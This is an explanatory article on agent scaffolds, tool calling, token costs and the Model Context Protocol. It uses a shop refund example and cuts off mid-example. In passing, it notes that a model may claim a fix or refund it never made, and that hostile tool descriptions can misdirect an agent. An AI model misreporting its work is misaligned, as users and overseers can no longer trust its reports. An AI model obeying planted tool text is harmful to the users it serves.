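# How tools, code execution and the Model Context Protocol extend what language models can do

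## What does a scaffold add to a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. A chatbot is such a model with a conversation window. In recent years developers have also connected language models to other software, so that the text a model writes can start a web search, change a file or run a program. The connecting software is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness, and a model together with its scaffold is an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines an agent in this way.

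An agent's abilities depend heavily on the connections its scaffold offers. The basic one is the tool call, structured text in which the model names an operation for the scaffold to carry out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, lets an AI application use tools and data that other programs provide. Many scaffolds also let the model write and run a program, which can replace a long series of separate tool calls.

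### A model on its own

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Software turns the input into a sequence of whole numbers, one per token. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns these back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, a text interface where people run programs by typing commands. Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output.

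Suppose a test for a small shop program applies a 10% discount to a price of 200 and expects 180, but the program returns 190. If a programmer pastes the function into a chat window, a good model will probably spot that the code subtracts 10 instead of 10%, and will write a corrected line. The model cannot edit the file on disk or search the other files for code that relies on the same mistake. It also cannot run the test, so any claim that the fix works is a prediction. In a new conversation, the model will have no record of the exchange unless someone sends the earlier text again.

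### The agent loop

The scaffold supplies the missing abilities with a loop. In Codex, the first request to the model contains general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's message, which in this example is "Fix the failing test".

The model's answer is either a message for the user or a tool call. The model hasn't seen any code yet, so it will probably call a tool, such as a command that runs the tests. The scaffold runs the command and collects the output, which shows one failure (expected 180, got 190). It appends the call and the output to the history and sends everything back to the model. The model then calls a tool to print the file with the discount function, and in its next answer it rewrites the faulty line. It then requests another test run. The discount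 test passes, but a different one fails because the same function also handled vouchers worth a flat 10. The new failure reaches the model as text, like everything else, and the model can address it in its next call. Once all the tests pass, the model writes a message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

That is the usual stopping rule, but it is weak on its own because a model can write "fixed" even when the test fails. Scaffolds can add other rules, such as a cap on steps or spending, or a final check that must pass before the scaffold accepts the answer.

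The model retains nothing between calls. Bolin explains that Codex therefore sends the full history with every request, so the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request is 100,000 tokens long and the hundred requests together come to about five million. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation. As long as the beginning of the input stays identical, the provider can reuse its earlier work, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. Codex therefore avoids editing earlier messages. When a user changes the permissions partway through, the scaffold adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one unchanged.

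The history must also fit in the context window. When it passes a threshold, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test of coding agents on evolving software, reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code compacted its history at about 160,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and Codex at about 245,000 of 272,000. Compaction keeps a long task going but can drop details that matter later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, gives the example of a safety constraint from the start of the task. A summary built around what the task needs can leave out such a rule if it has not yet come up.

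### The parts of a scaffold

Authors draw the boundaries differently. Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold into six components, while Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed how much scaffolds affect scores and costs, work from a looser list that also includes majority votes over several attempts. Most scaffolds have some version of these parts:

- Instructions: standing text about the job and how to go about it, such as "run the tests before you finish".
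- Tools: the operations that the model can request, here printing a file, editing it and running a command.
- Control loop: the code that calls the model, carries out its requests and determines when to continue, retry or stop.
- Context management: the rules for what goes into each request and what compaction removes.
- Memory: notes that outlast one conversation, for instance that vouchers and discounts share a function.
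- Checks: tests, permission prompts and other controls on what the model proposes or has already changed.
- Calls to other models: requests to a second model, or a second copy of the same one, to search the code or review the fix.

An agent can have all the tools it needs and still use them badly. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) kept the model and tools fixed but changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then told it to continue. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose in all four model settings. The agent also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than better control.

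### From a bare shell to a full product

A scaffold can consist of just the loop and one tool, a shell, which is the program that reads typed commands. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compares models by running them all in such a scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which it describes as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". The shell gives the agent access to nearly every other program on the machine, so the agent can run the shop's tests, print the file and rewrite the line. A tutorial from the publisher O'Reilly notes that the same tool lets a coding agent rename photos, convert files or install software, which makes the agent general-purpose. The tutorial also warns that the tool could delete an entire filesystem, and recommends running it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine.

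*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, rates Claude Code's system for running several agents together as the most sophisticated of the group. The main agent can start sub-agents, each with its own instructions, permitted tools, choice of model and limit on turns. Built-in sub-agents search the code, plan a design or run tests. The scaffold gives each sub-agent a separate copy of its record of the files, so that sub-agents do not corrupt each other's view. Stopping the main agent also stops its sub-agents. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes the version that Anthropic offers to developers as of July 2026, in which the model can write a script that starts up to 1,000 sub-agents, 16 at a time. Notes carry over from one session to the next, and compaction is automatic.

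For the discount bug, the two scaffolds would probably lead to much the same commands in much the same order. The larger one helps more when the task is to search 400 files for the reason last month's invoices are wrong. The history may outgrow the context window during such a task, and the larger scaffold can run several searches in parallel without adding all their results to the main agent's history.

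### Why long tasks are sensitive to the scaffold

A scaffold matters more as tasks get longer, because small improvements in the reliability of each step compound. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the scaffold returns test results and error messages that let the agent repair half of its errors immediately, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995. This gain of half a percentage point per step raises the chance of completing the task to 0.995^50, or about 78%.

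| Steps | No repair (0.99 per step) | Half of errors repaired (0.995 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% |

In this model, repairing half the errors improves the chance of finishing a task about as much as halving the task's length. By the same arithmetic, a scaffold lowers that chance if its confusing output causes one extra error in every hundred steps.

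The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is a simplification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and because links between steps can push the true figure well above or well below it. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption directly, using chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in which an agent works through requests to simulated web services. It reports results for 19 models, all run in one simple scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. If the subtasks were independent, its pass rate for a full chain would be about 35% (0.949^20), but it was 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact of grading, since the grader for a chain checks only the final result and the earlier steps on which it depends.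 The other likely reason is that failures cluster, because a model that succeeds in the early part of a simulated world tends to succeed in the rest. The experiment does not separate these two effects, so the gap is a poor guide to how far real work departs from the formula.

Evidence on task length supports the same conclusion. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a human would need for the task. This is another form of the independence assumption. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned this proposal after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through t minutes is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k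 were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on very short ones.

Within a single run, though, one error often makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold, running GPT-4, which is now an old model. SWE-agent's file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Both findings can hold because runs that go wrong early drop out of the count, so those still going after an hour are disproportionately the ones on easier tasks or on the right track.

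A second model in the same paper includes errors that do not end a run immediately. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If contaminated runs cannot recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but the pattern explains why so much work on scaffolds goes into detecting and undoing errors.

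A scaffold that shows a model its results does not ensure that the model corrects its errors. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out errors that agents caught in time, but it shows that agents can fail to use evidence in their context window. Scaffolds also introduce failures of their own. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the lead agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

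### Where the loop came from

The "ReAct" in SWE-bench's description is a method from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). Most earlier work had language models either reason in text or choose actions. *ReAct* had Google's model PaLM alternate between the two. The model wrote a thought, took an action, read the observation that came back, then wrote another thought. For factual questions, its only actions were searching Wikipedia for a page, finding a phrase on the page and finishing with an answer. It learned the format from a handful of worked examples in its instructions.

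ReAct helped most on tasks where the model had to act. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best ReAct instructions and 45% with the best version without written thoughts. In a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% and 30%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of the HotpotQA failures, invented facts explained 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's, but ReAct made more reasoning errors and sometimes kept repeating the same step.

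*ReAct* attributed its 2022 scores to the mix of thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed this and traced the performance to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks. The objection weakens that explanation more than it weakens the loop itself. The loop now relies less on such examples because developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors.

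By 2026, agents were using the same cycle of call, result and next call to diagnose and fix problems across whole code repositories. Guo and colleagues name Devin, Claude Code and Codex as examples. In October 2026, Rodionov reported runs of a single Codex-based agent on unfamiliar games, labyrinths and practical command-line jobs, with no changes to its code. The question-answering version of ReAct stopped after at most seven steps, whereas an agent such as Codex can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

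## How does a model call a tool?

In the agent loop, the model outputs a request for an action and the scaffold performs it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the format of these requests for the company's models, and other providers' interfaces work in much the same way.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the shop with the discount bug also runs a customer-service agent and wants it to handle refunds. The scaffold describes the refund tool to the model with a definition like this one:

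```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. ORD-1042"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "other"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
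    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The definition is in JSON, a common text format for named values. The description states what the tool is for. The `parameters` part is a schema, a formal statement of the arguments a valid call must contain. This one requires an order number, an amount and one of three reasons, and allows no other arguments. The program that pays the refund is not in the definition, and the model never receives it.

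A customer now writes that the lamp in order ORD-1042 arrived broken and asks for 20 euros back. The model might answer with this text:

```
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "ORD-1042", "amount": 20, "reason": "damaged"}
}
```

The scaffold looks up the program that belongs to the name and checks the arguments. It can use the schema for some checks, such as whether the amount is a number. It needs the shop's data to check that the order exists, belongs to this customer and cost at least 20 euros. If a check fails, the scaffold can return an error message, and the model can try again. If every check passes, the scaffold runs the program and returns its output, perhaps "Refunded 20.00 EUR", with the same `call_id`. The model can write several calls in one response, so it needs the ID to match each result to its call. The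 model then makes another call or replies to the customer.

The model only requests the refund. No money moves until the scaffold runs the program, and the scaffold can block the request or require a person's approval first. So if the model writes "I have refunded you" without making a call, no refund is issued.

This division of labour also lets developers keep passwords away from the model. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe a product of their company, Arcade, that sits between agents and about 8,200 business tools. It holds users' credentials and, before each call, checks that the user has given consent for the service and that the agent may use the tool. If consent is missing, the product sends the model an approval link for the user instead of a result.

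### How models learn to write calls

The ReAct model of 2022 learned its call format from a few worked examples in its instructions. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to call tools, using training data that the model mostly produced itself. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

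GPT-J first read ordinary web text and proposed places where a call might help. In a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, "or 29%", passed a test, it might insert a calculator call for 400/1400 just before the percentage. The researchers' software then ran each proposed call and measured whether the result made the following words easier to predict. The measure was the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next words a low probability. Schick and colleagues kept a call only if

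L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The call therefore had to help because of its result. At a threshold of 1.0, about 61,000 examples of Wikipedia search survived, but only 994 of the calculator.

Finally, they trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place. When the finished model wrote the symbol that announces a result, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the answer and let it continue. On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer scored between 5 and 19 percentage points above the best version of GPT-J without tools. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size. Much of this gain came from the knowledge of another language model, which served as the question-answering tool and which Toolformer nearly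 always called. Toolformer could make only one call per input in these tests, so it could not use one result to make a second call.

OpenAI introduced function calling as a commercial feature in June 2023, four months after *Toolformer*, according to the online textbook chapter *Function Calling Mechanism Explained*. The feature let developers describe their own tools in a request and get structured calls back.

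Training on tool use has since become much larger and usually runs in stages. *MidTool* (2026) adds tool-use data in a middle phase, between general pretraining and the final tuning. It then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 examples and applies reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small model, builds practice tasks from thousands of specifications of real tools, collected from MCP marketplaces. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) uses MCP as the interface during training and reports higher rewards in software engineering, research and general tool use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on terminal use, web search, general tool use and other skills, with more than 100 million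 attempts at tasks.

OpenAI also trained o3 and o4-mini to call tools during their reasoning, according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, and *Using GPT-5.4* mentions further training on specific tools for that model. A model may therefore handle a familiar tool better than an equivalent one with an unfamiliar format.

The strongest models depend less on familiarity. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) scrambled its tools so that agents had to learn by trial what each one did. Most models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, completed no episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every one. But when the benchmark combined scrambling with random failures and other disturbances, Sonnet 5's completion rate fell to zero and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 20%.

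### Valid syntax and sensible choices

Training makes well-formed calls likely, but a missing bracket or an invented argument can still break one. Constrained decoding rules out such errors. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

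Suppose the model has just written `"reason":` in the refund call and gives 50% to "faulty", 30% to "damaged", 5% each to "late" and "other", and the remaining 10% to other words (assuming each word is one token). The schema allows only "damaged", "late" and "other", which together have 40%. After rescaling, "damaged" has 75%, "late" and "other" have 12.5% each, and "faulty" has zero, even though it was the most likely word before. Schick and colleagues used a cruder form of this operation to turn off Toolformer's calls, setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero.

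OpenAI added this guarantee in August 2024. Developers turn it on with the `strict` setting in the definition above. OpenAI recommends always using it, because without it calls may not follow the schema.

The guarantee covers only the format of the call. A refund for ORD-1024 fits the schema as well as one for ORD-1042, and so does a refund for a customer who wanted a replacement. A strict schema can even lead a model to make up a value. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field to be present, so a model that doesn't know the amount must still write some number if it makes the call. Developers can avoid this by also allowing `null`, which lets the model leave the field empty.

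### Wrong tools, wrong arguments and ignored errors

The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect parameters, according to Anthropic's post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025). Both are more likely when tools have similar names, and Anthropic gives `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` as an example. Tool descriptions often don't help much. *SING* (2026), a paper on finding tools, lists common faults in MCP tool descriptions, including unclear purposes, unstated limits and unexplained parameters.

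A correct call can also fail or return something false, and agents handle this poorly. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites research in which agents mostly failed to diagnose recoverable tool faults, and other work in which they used wrong tool output in their answers even after noting a conflict in their reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, agents rarely stopped querying a source after judging its results useless. Scaffolds can help by returning informative errors. For example, "Order not found; order numbers look like ORD-1042" helps the model correct its call more than "Error 400" does.

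A clear tool definition can prevent many incorrect calls. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information given to the model. It also recommends designing functions so that invalid calls are harder to make. For example, a light-switch function with separate `on` and `off` arguments allows a call that sets both to true, which a single argument would prevent. If the scaffold already has the order number, it shouldupply the value itself, and the schema should omit that argument. Because tool descriptions influence the model's choices, a hostile author can use them to misdirect an agent.

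Example calls convey conventions that a schema cannot express. In Anthropic's example of a tool for creating support tickets, the schema defines the due date as a string but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or when to include the reporter's contact details. Three sample calls show the model both: a critical bug with every field filled in, a feature request with a few, and an internal task with only a title. In Anthropic's internal testing, such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Anthropic did not describe the tasks or say how many there were, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tools. OpenAI's guide also recommends examples, especially to correct recurring errors, but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models, so developers need to test them on the model they are using.

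Records of what tools return can also help a model use them. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) gave such records to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy on 400 tasks rose from 36.4% to 43.0%. EasyTool, an earlier method that rewrites documentation into short instructions, reached 42.0% on the same tasks, so the records had no clear advantage over rewritten documentation.

### What tools cost in tokens

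Longer descriptions and examples have a price, because the model reads every loaded definition again at each call. Let P be the fixed preamble, meaning the instructions and tool definitions, and let each step add r tokens of calls and results. The first model call reads P tokens, the second P + r, and the n-th P + (n − 1)r. Adding these up gives the total input:

nP + rn(n − 1)/2

A realistic value for P is about 55,000 tokens, which Anthropic's post gives as the size of the definitions for 58 tools from five MCP servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk). With r = 2,000 and n = 20, the model reads the preamble 20 times, for 20 × 55,000 = 1.1 million tokens, and the growing history adds 2,000 × 190 = 380,000. The preamble therefore makes up about three quarters of the 1.48 million total. The history contributes more tokens than the preamble only after n = 2P/r + 1 = 56 calls.

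Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) measured the same imbalance between input and output in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, averaged 27,268 input tokens and 271 output tokens per request.

Caching lowers the price of this rereading. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, found that Claude Code bills matched a rate of 1.25 times the normal input price for text entering the cache and 0.1 times for text read from it. At a normal price of $3 per million tokens, the 20 calls cost $4.44 without caching. With caching, 93,000 tokens enter the cache once and the model reads the other 1.387 million from it, for about $0.76 in total. The model still processes 1.48 million input tokens over the run, and the definitions still occupy 55,000 tokens of the context window at every step.

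The number of steps has a large effect on the bill. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one task with one configuration took anywhere from 7 to 18 turns. With the values above, 7 turns would use 427,000 tokens and 18 would use about 1.3 million. Trimming tool results can therefore backfire if it adds steps. In the experiments by Weinberger and Hozez, the most aggressive compression removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens but raised the bill by 6.8%. Compression sometimes led the agent to search again or take extra diagnostic steps, and each additional step sent the whole history again. There was also little to save, because tool outputs made up only 3.3% of the cost in a sample of 1,212 sessions, while the system prompt and tool definitions made up 74.7%. These sessions averaged about ten requests each, so tool outputs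 would probably make up a larger share in longer ones.

### Loading definitions on demand

Tool search reduces P by keeping most definitions out of the context window until the model needs them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a version in which the developer still sends every definition to Anthropic's servers but marks most of them as deferred. The model initially sees only a search tool and a few frequently used tools. To find another, it writes a search pattern or a plain-language query. The server matches this against tool names, descriptions and arguments, and returns up to five tools by default. Their full definitions then appear at that point in the conversation, and the model can call the tools as usual. The beginning of the input doesn't change, so the cache remains valid. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar system, in which the model starts with short descriptions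 of groups of tools and loads the details later.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The formula shows what the reduction is worth over a whole task, again with r = 2,000 and leaving out the extra search steps and any compaction:

| Model calls | All tools loaded (P = 77,000) | Tool search (P = 8,700) | Saving |
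|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 405,000 | 63,500 | 84% |
| 20 | 1.92 million | 554,000 | 71% |
| 50 | 6.30 million | 2.89 million | 54% |
| 100 | 17.60 million | 10.77 million | 39% |

The saving shrinks on long tasks because tool search doesn't reduce the results that accumulate in the context window. Code mode addresses this by having a script process results outside the context window.

A shorter list can also make the right tool easier to pick. Anthropic reported that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% on its internal MCP tests of 2025 models. The newer Opus 4.5 gained much less, rising from 79.5% to 88.1%. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reported that selection accuracy on ToolBench, a public benchmark, fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640 when the model saw the full list. Accuracy held steady with methods that narrowed the list first.

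Tests of newer models on complete tasks show that tool search saves tokens but doesn't clearly improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 47% fewer tokens and the same accuracy on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers. Partee and colleagues compared Arcade's search system with a fixed list of 100 tools on multi-step office work. Input fell by 17% for Codex and 40% for Claude Code, but the 40% overstates the effect of search because Arcade's system also kept large tool results out of the conversation in those runs. Codex completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 without, while Claude Code completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 without. Both tests come from companies that sell tool search, but a vendor has little reason to understate an accuracy gain. Accuracy probably showed no clear gain because current models already choose well from a list of a hundred or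 so tools.

Searching for tools can also increase input. In Arcade's tests, Codex workflows with one search used 28% less input than with the fixed list, but those with three searches used 32% more. On short lookups with 8 to 37 tools available, search increased input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list uses less input below about 25 to 28 tools.

The agent can also use only the tools that the search finds. In a small test, Arcade, a competitor, tried Anthropic's search on 25 simple requests among about 4,000 tools. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 requests when searching with patterns and for 16 with plain-language queries. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark with 511 tools and a basic keyword search, better reflects whole tasks, where an agent can search repeatedly. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the expected tools, and a weaker one found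 70%. Better ranking will not prevent every miss, because the agent must first recognise what it needs. In Arcade's Codex runs, the first search missed 24 required tools, and Partee and colleagues attributed only one of these misses to the ranking. Most of the others came from how the agent divided up the task.

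## What is the Model Context Protocol and how does it work?

The shop's refund tool was built for a single scaffold. If the shop also wants staff to issue refunds from a desktop assistant or a coding agent, someone has to build the connection again for each application. Connecting M applications to N services this way takes up to M × N pieces of software, which InventiveHQ's *What Is the Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* calls the "M×N problem". If every application and service implements one shared standard, M + N pieces are enough. For 10 applications and 200 services, that means 210 instead of 2,000.

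The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how an application requests a service's list of tools, how it calls one and what form the result takes. It doesn't specify the tools themselves, so two shops can offer quite different refund tools. MCP can leave this open because the model works out what to call from the descriptions in the tool definitions, which a scaffold can supply while the agent is running. A conventional program can only use operations that its programmer knew about in advance.

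### Hosts, clients and servers

The AI application, called the host, contains the scaffold and calls the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, and a client is the component inside the host that communicates with one server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host. It creates one client for the server from Sentry, a service that records software errors, and another for a server that handles local files.

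Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Resources are data for the application to read, and prompts are reusable templates for instructions. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that lists the tables and columns, and a prompt with a few worked examples of good queries.

A server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere. For a local server, the host usually starts the program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. For a remote server, the client sends each message over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The messages have the same format in both cases. A remote server typically serves many users, so it has to identify them. MCP recommends OAuth for this, a widespread standard in which the user logs in with the service and the application receives a limited token instead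 of the password. A local server gets any credentials it needs from its environment, such as settings on the machine.

### Listing and calling a tool

That format is JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run an operation. Each request has an ID, a method and parameters, and the response repeats the ID. Suppose the shop moves its refund tool to an MCP server. The client first asks what the server offers:

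```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
    }
  }
}
```

Both entries under `_meta` are compulsory in the current version. The first gives the protocol version, and the second lists the optional features that the client supports. Here the client can put questions to the user, which MCP calls elicitation (a different sense from the one in AI evaluation). The server replies:

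```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "order_id": {"type": "string"},
          "amount": {"type": "number"},
          "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "other"]}
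        },
        "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The last two fields let the client reuse this list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, but tell shared systems along the way not to store it for other users. The scaffold converts the definition into the format that its model provider expects and includes it in the next request to the model. When the model writes a call to `issue_refund`, the scaffold looks up which server the tool came from, and the client sends this message (with the same `_meta` field, omitted here):

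```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order_id": "ORD-1042", "amount": 20, "reason": "damaged"}
  }
}
```

The server pays the refund and answers:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Refunded 20.00 EUR"}],
    "isError": false
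  }
}
```

The scaffold copies the text into the model's history as the result of the call. The JSON-RPC messages never need to appear in that history. The server receives the arguments but not the conversation, except for any parts the model includes in the arguments.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, distinguishes two kinds of error. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool exists but the amount in the request is wrong, for example because the order cost only 15 euros, the server should return an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. Clients should pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the amount.

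Servers should list their tools in the same order every time, because reordering them would prevent the model provider from reusing its cache. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so a host connected to two servers that each offer a tool called `search` needs its own way to tell the tools apart, such as adding a prefix to each name.

### From an Anthropic project to a shared standard

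MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic. The two spent the next few months building it, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, as Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, recount. Each version of the specification has a date as its name:

| Version | Main changes |
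|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First release |
| 2025-03-26 | Remote servers and authorisation |
| 2025-06-18 | Questions to the user, structured results |
| 2025-11-25 | Experimental support for long tasks, questions that send the user to a web page |
| 2026-07-28 | No sessions, formal extensions, stricter authorisation, deprecation policy |

The project adopted formal rules for proposing changes in July 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. No single AI company now owns the standard, although Soria Parra is still one of its lead maintainers. In November 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists messaging between agents and a way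 to establish an agent's identity among the priorities for upcoming versions.

Anthropic's competitors also use the protocol. OpenAI is bringing full MCP support to ChatGPT, including for tools that take actions. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all endorsed the July 2026 version in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Microsoft credited MCP with letting its Foundry platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. Makers of creative software, such as the 3D program Blender and the video editor DaVinci Resolve, have added MCP servers.

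The most complete adoption figures are downloads of the project's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 5 billion downloads in total, over 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Monthly downloads rose from about 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. These figures overstate the number of people using the SDKs, because automated build systems can download the same library every time they run. The roughly eightfold growth is more informative than the total, though some of it may come from more automated builds.

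Data on actual use is less complete. In July 2026 Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August reached 98 times their January level. It gives no absolute number, and the January level may have been low because OpenAI was expanding access to connected tools during that period. Resend, an email service for developers, passed one million MCP calls in a month.

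### The end of sessions

The July 2026 version changed how every call works. In the first version, each client kept "one stateful session per server" (Model Context Protocol, 2024), so the server could remember earlier messages and use them to interpret later ones. This suits a local server with a single user but is awkward for a remote service with thousands.

Under the November 2025 version, a client that wanted a refund over HTTP first had to introduce itself:

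```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"},
            "capabilities": {}, "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The server could answer with a session ID, which the client then had to attach to everything it sent. After a short confirmation from the client, the call itself could follow:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
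Mcp-Session-Id: 7be2-shop-0419

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "ORD-1042", "amount": 20,
                          "reason": "damaged"}}}
```

Now one request is enough:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
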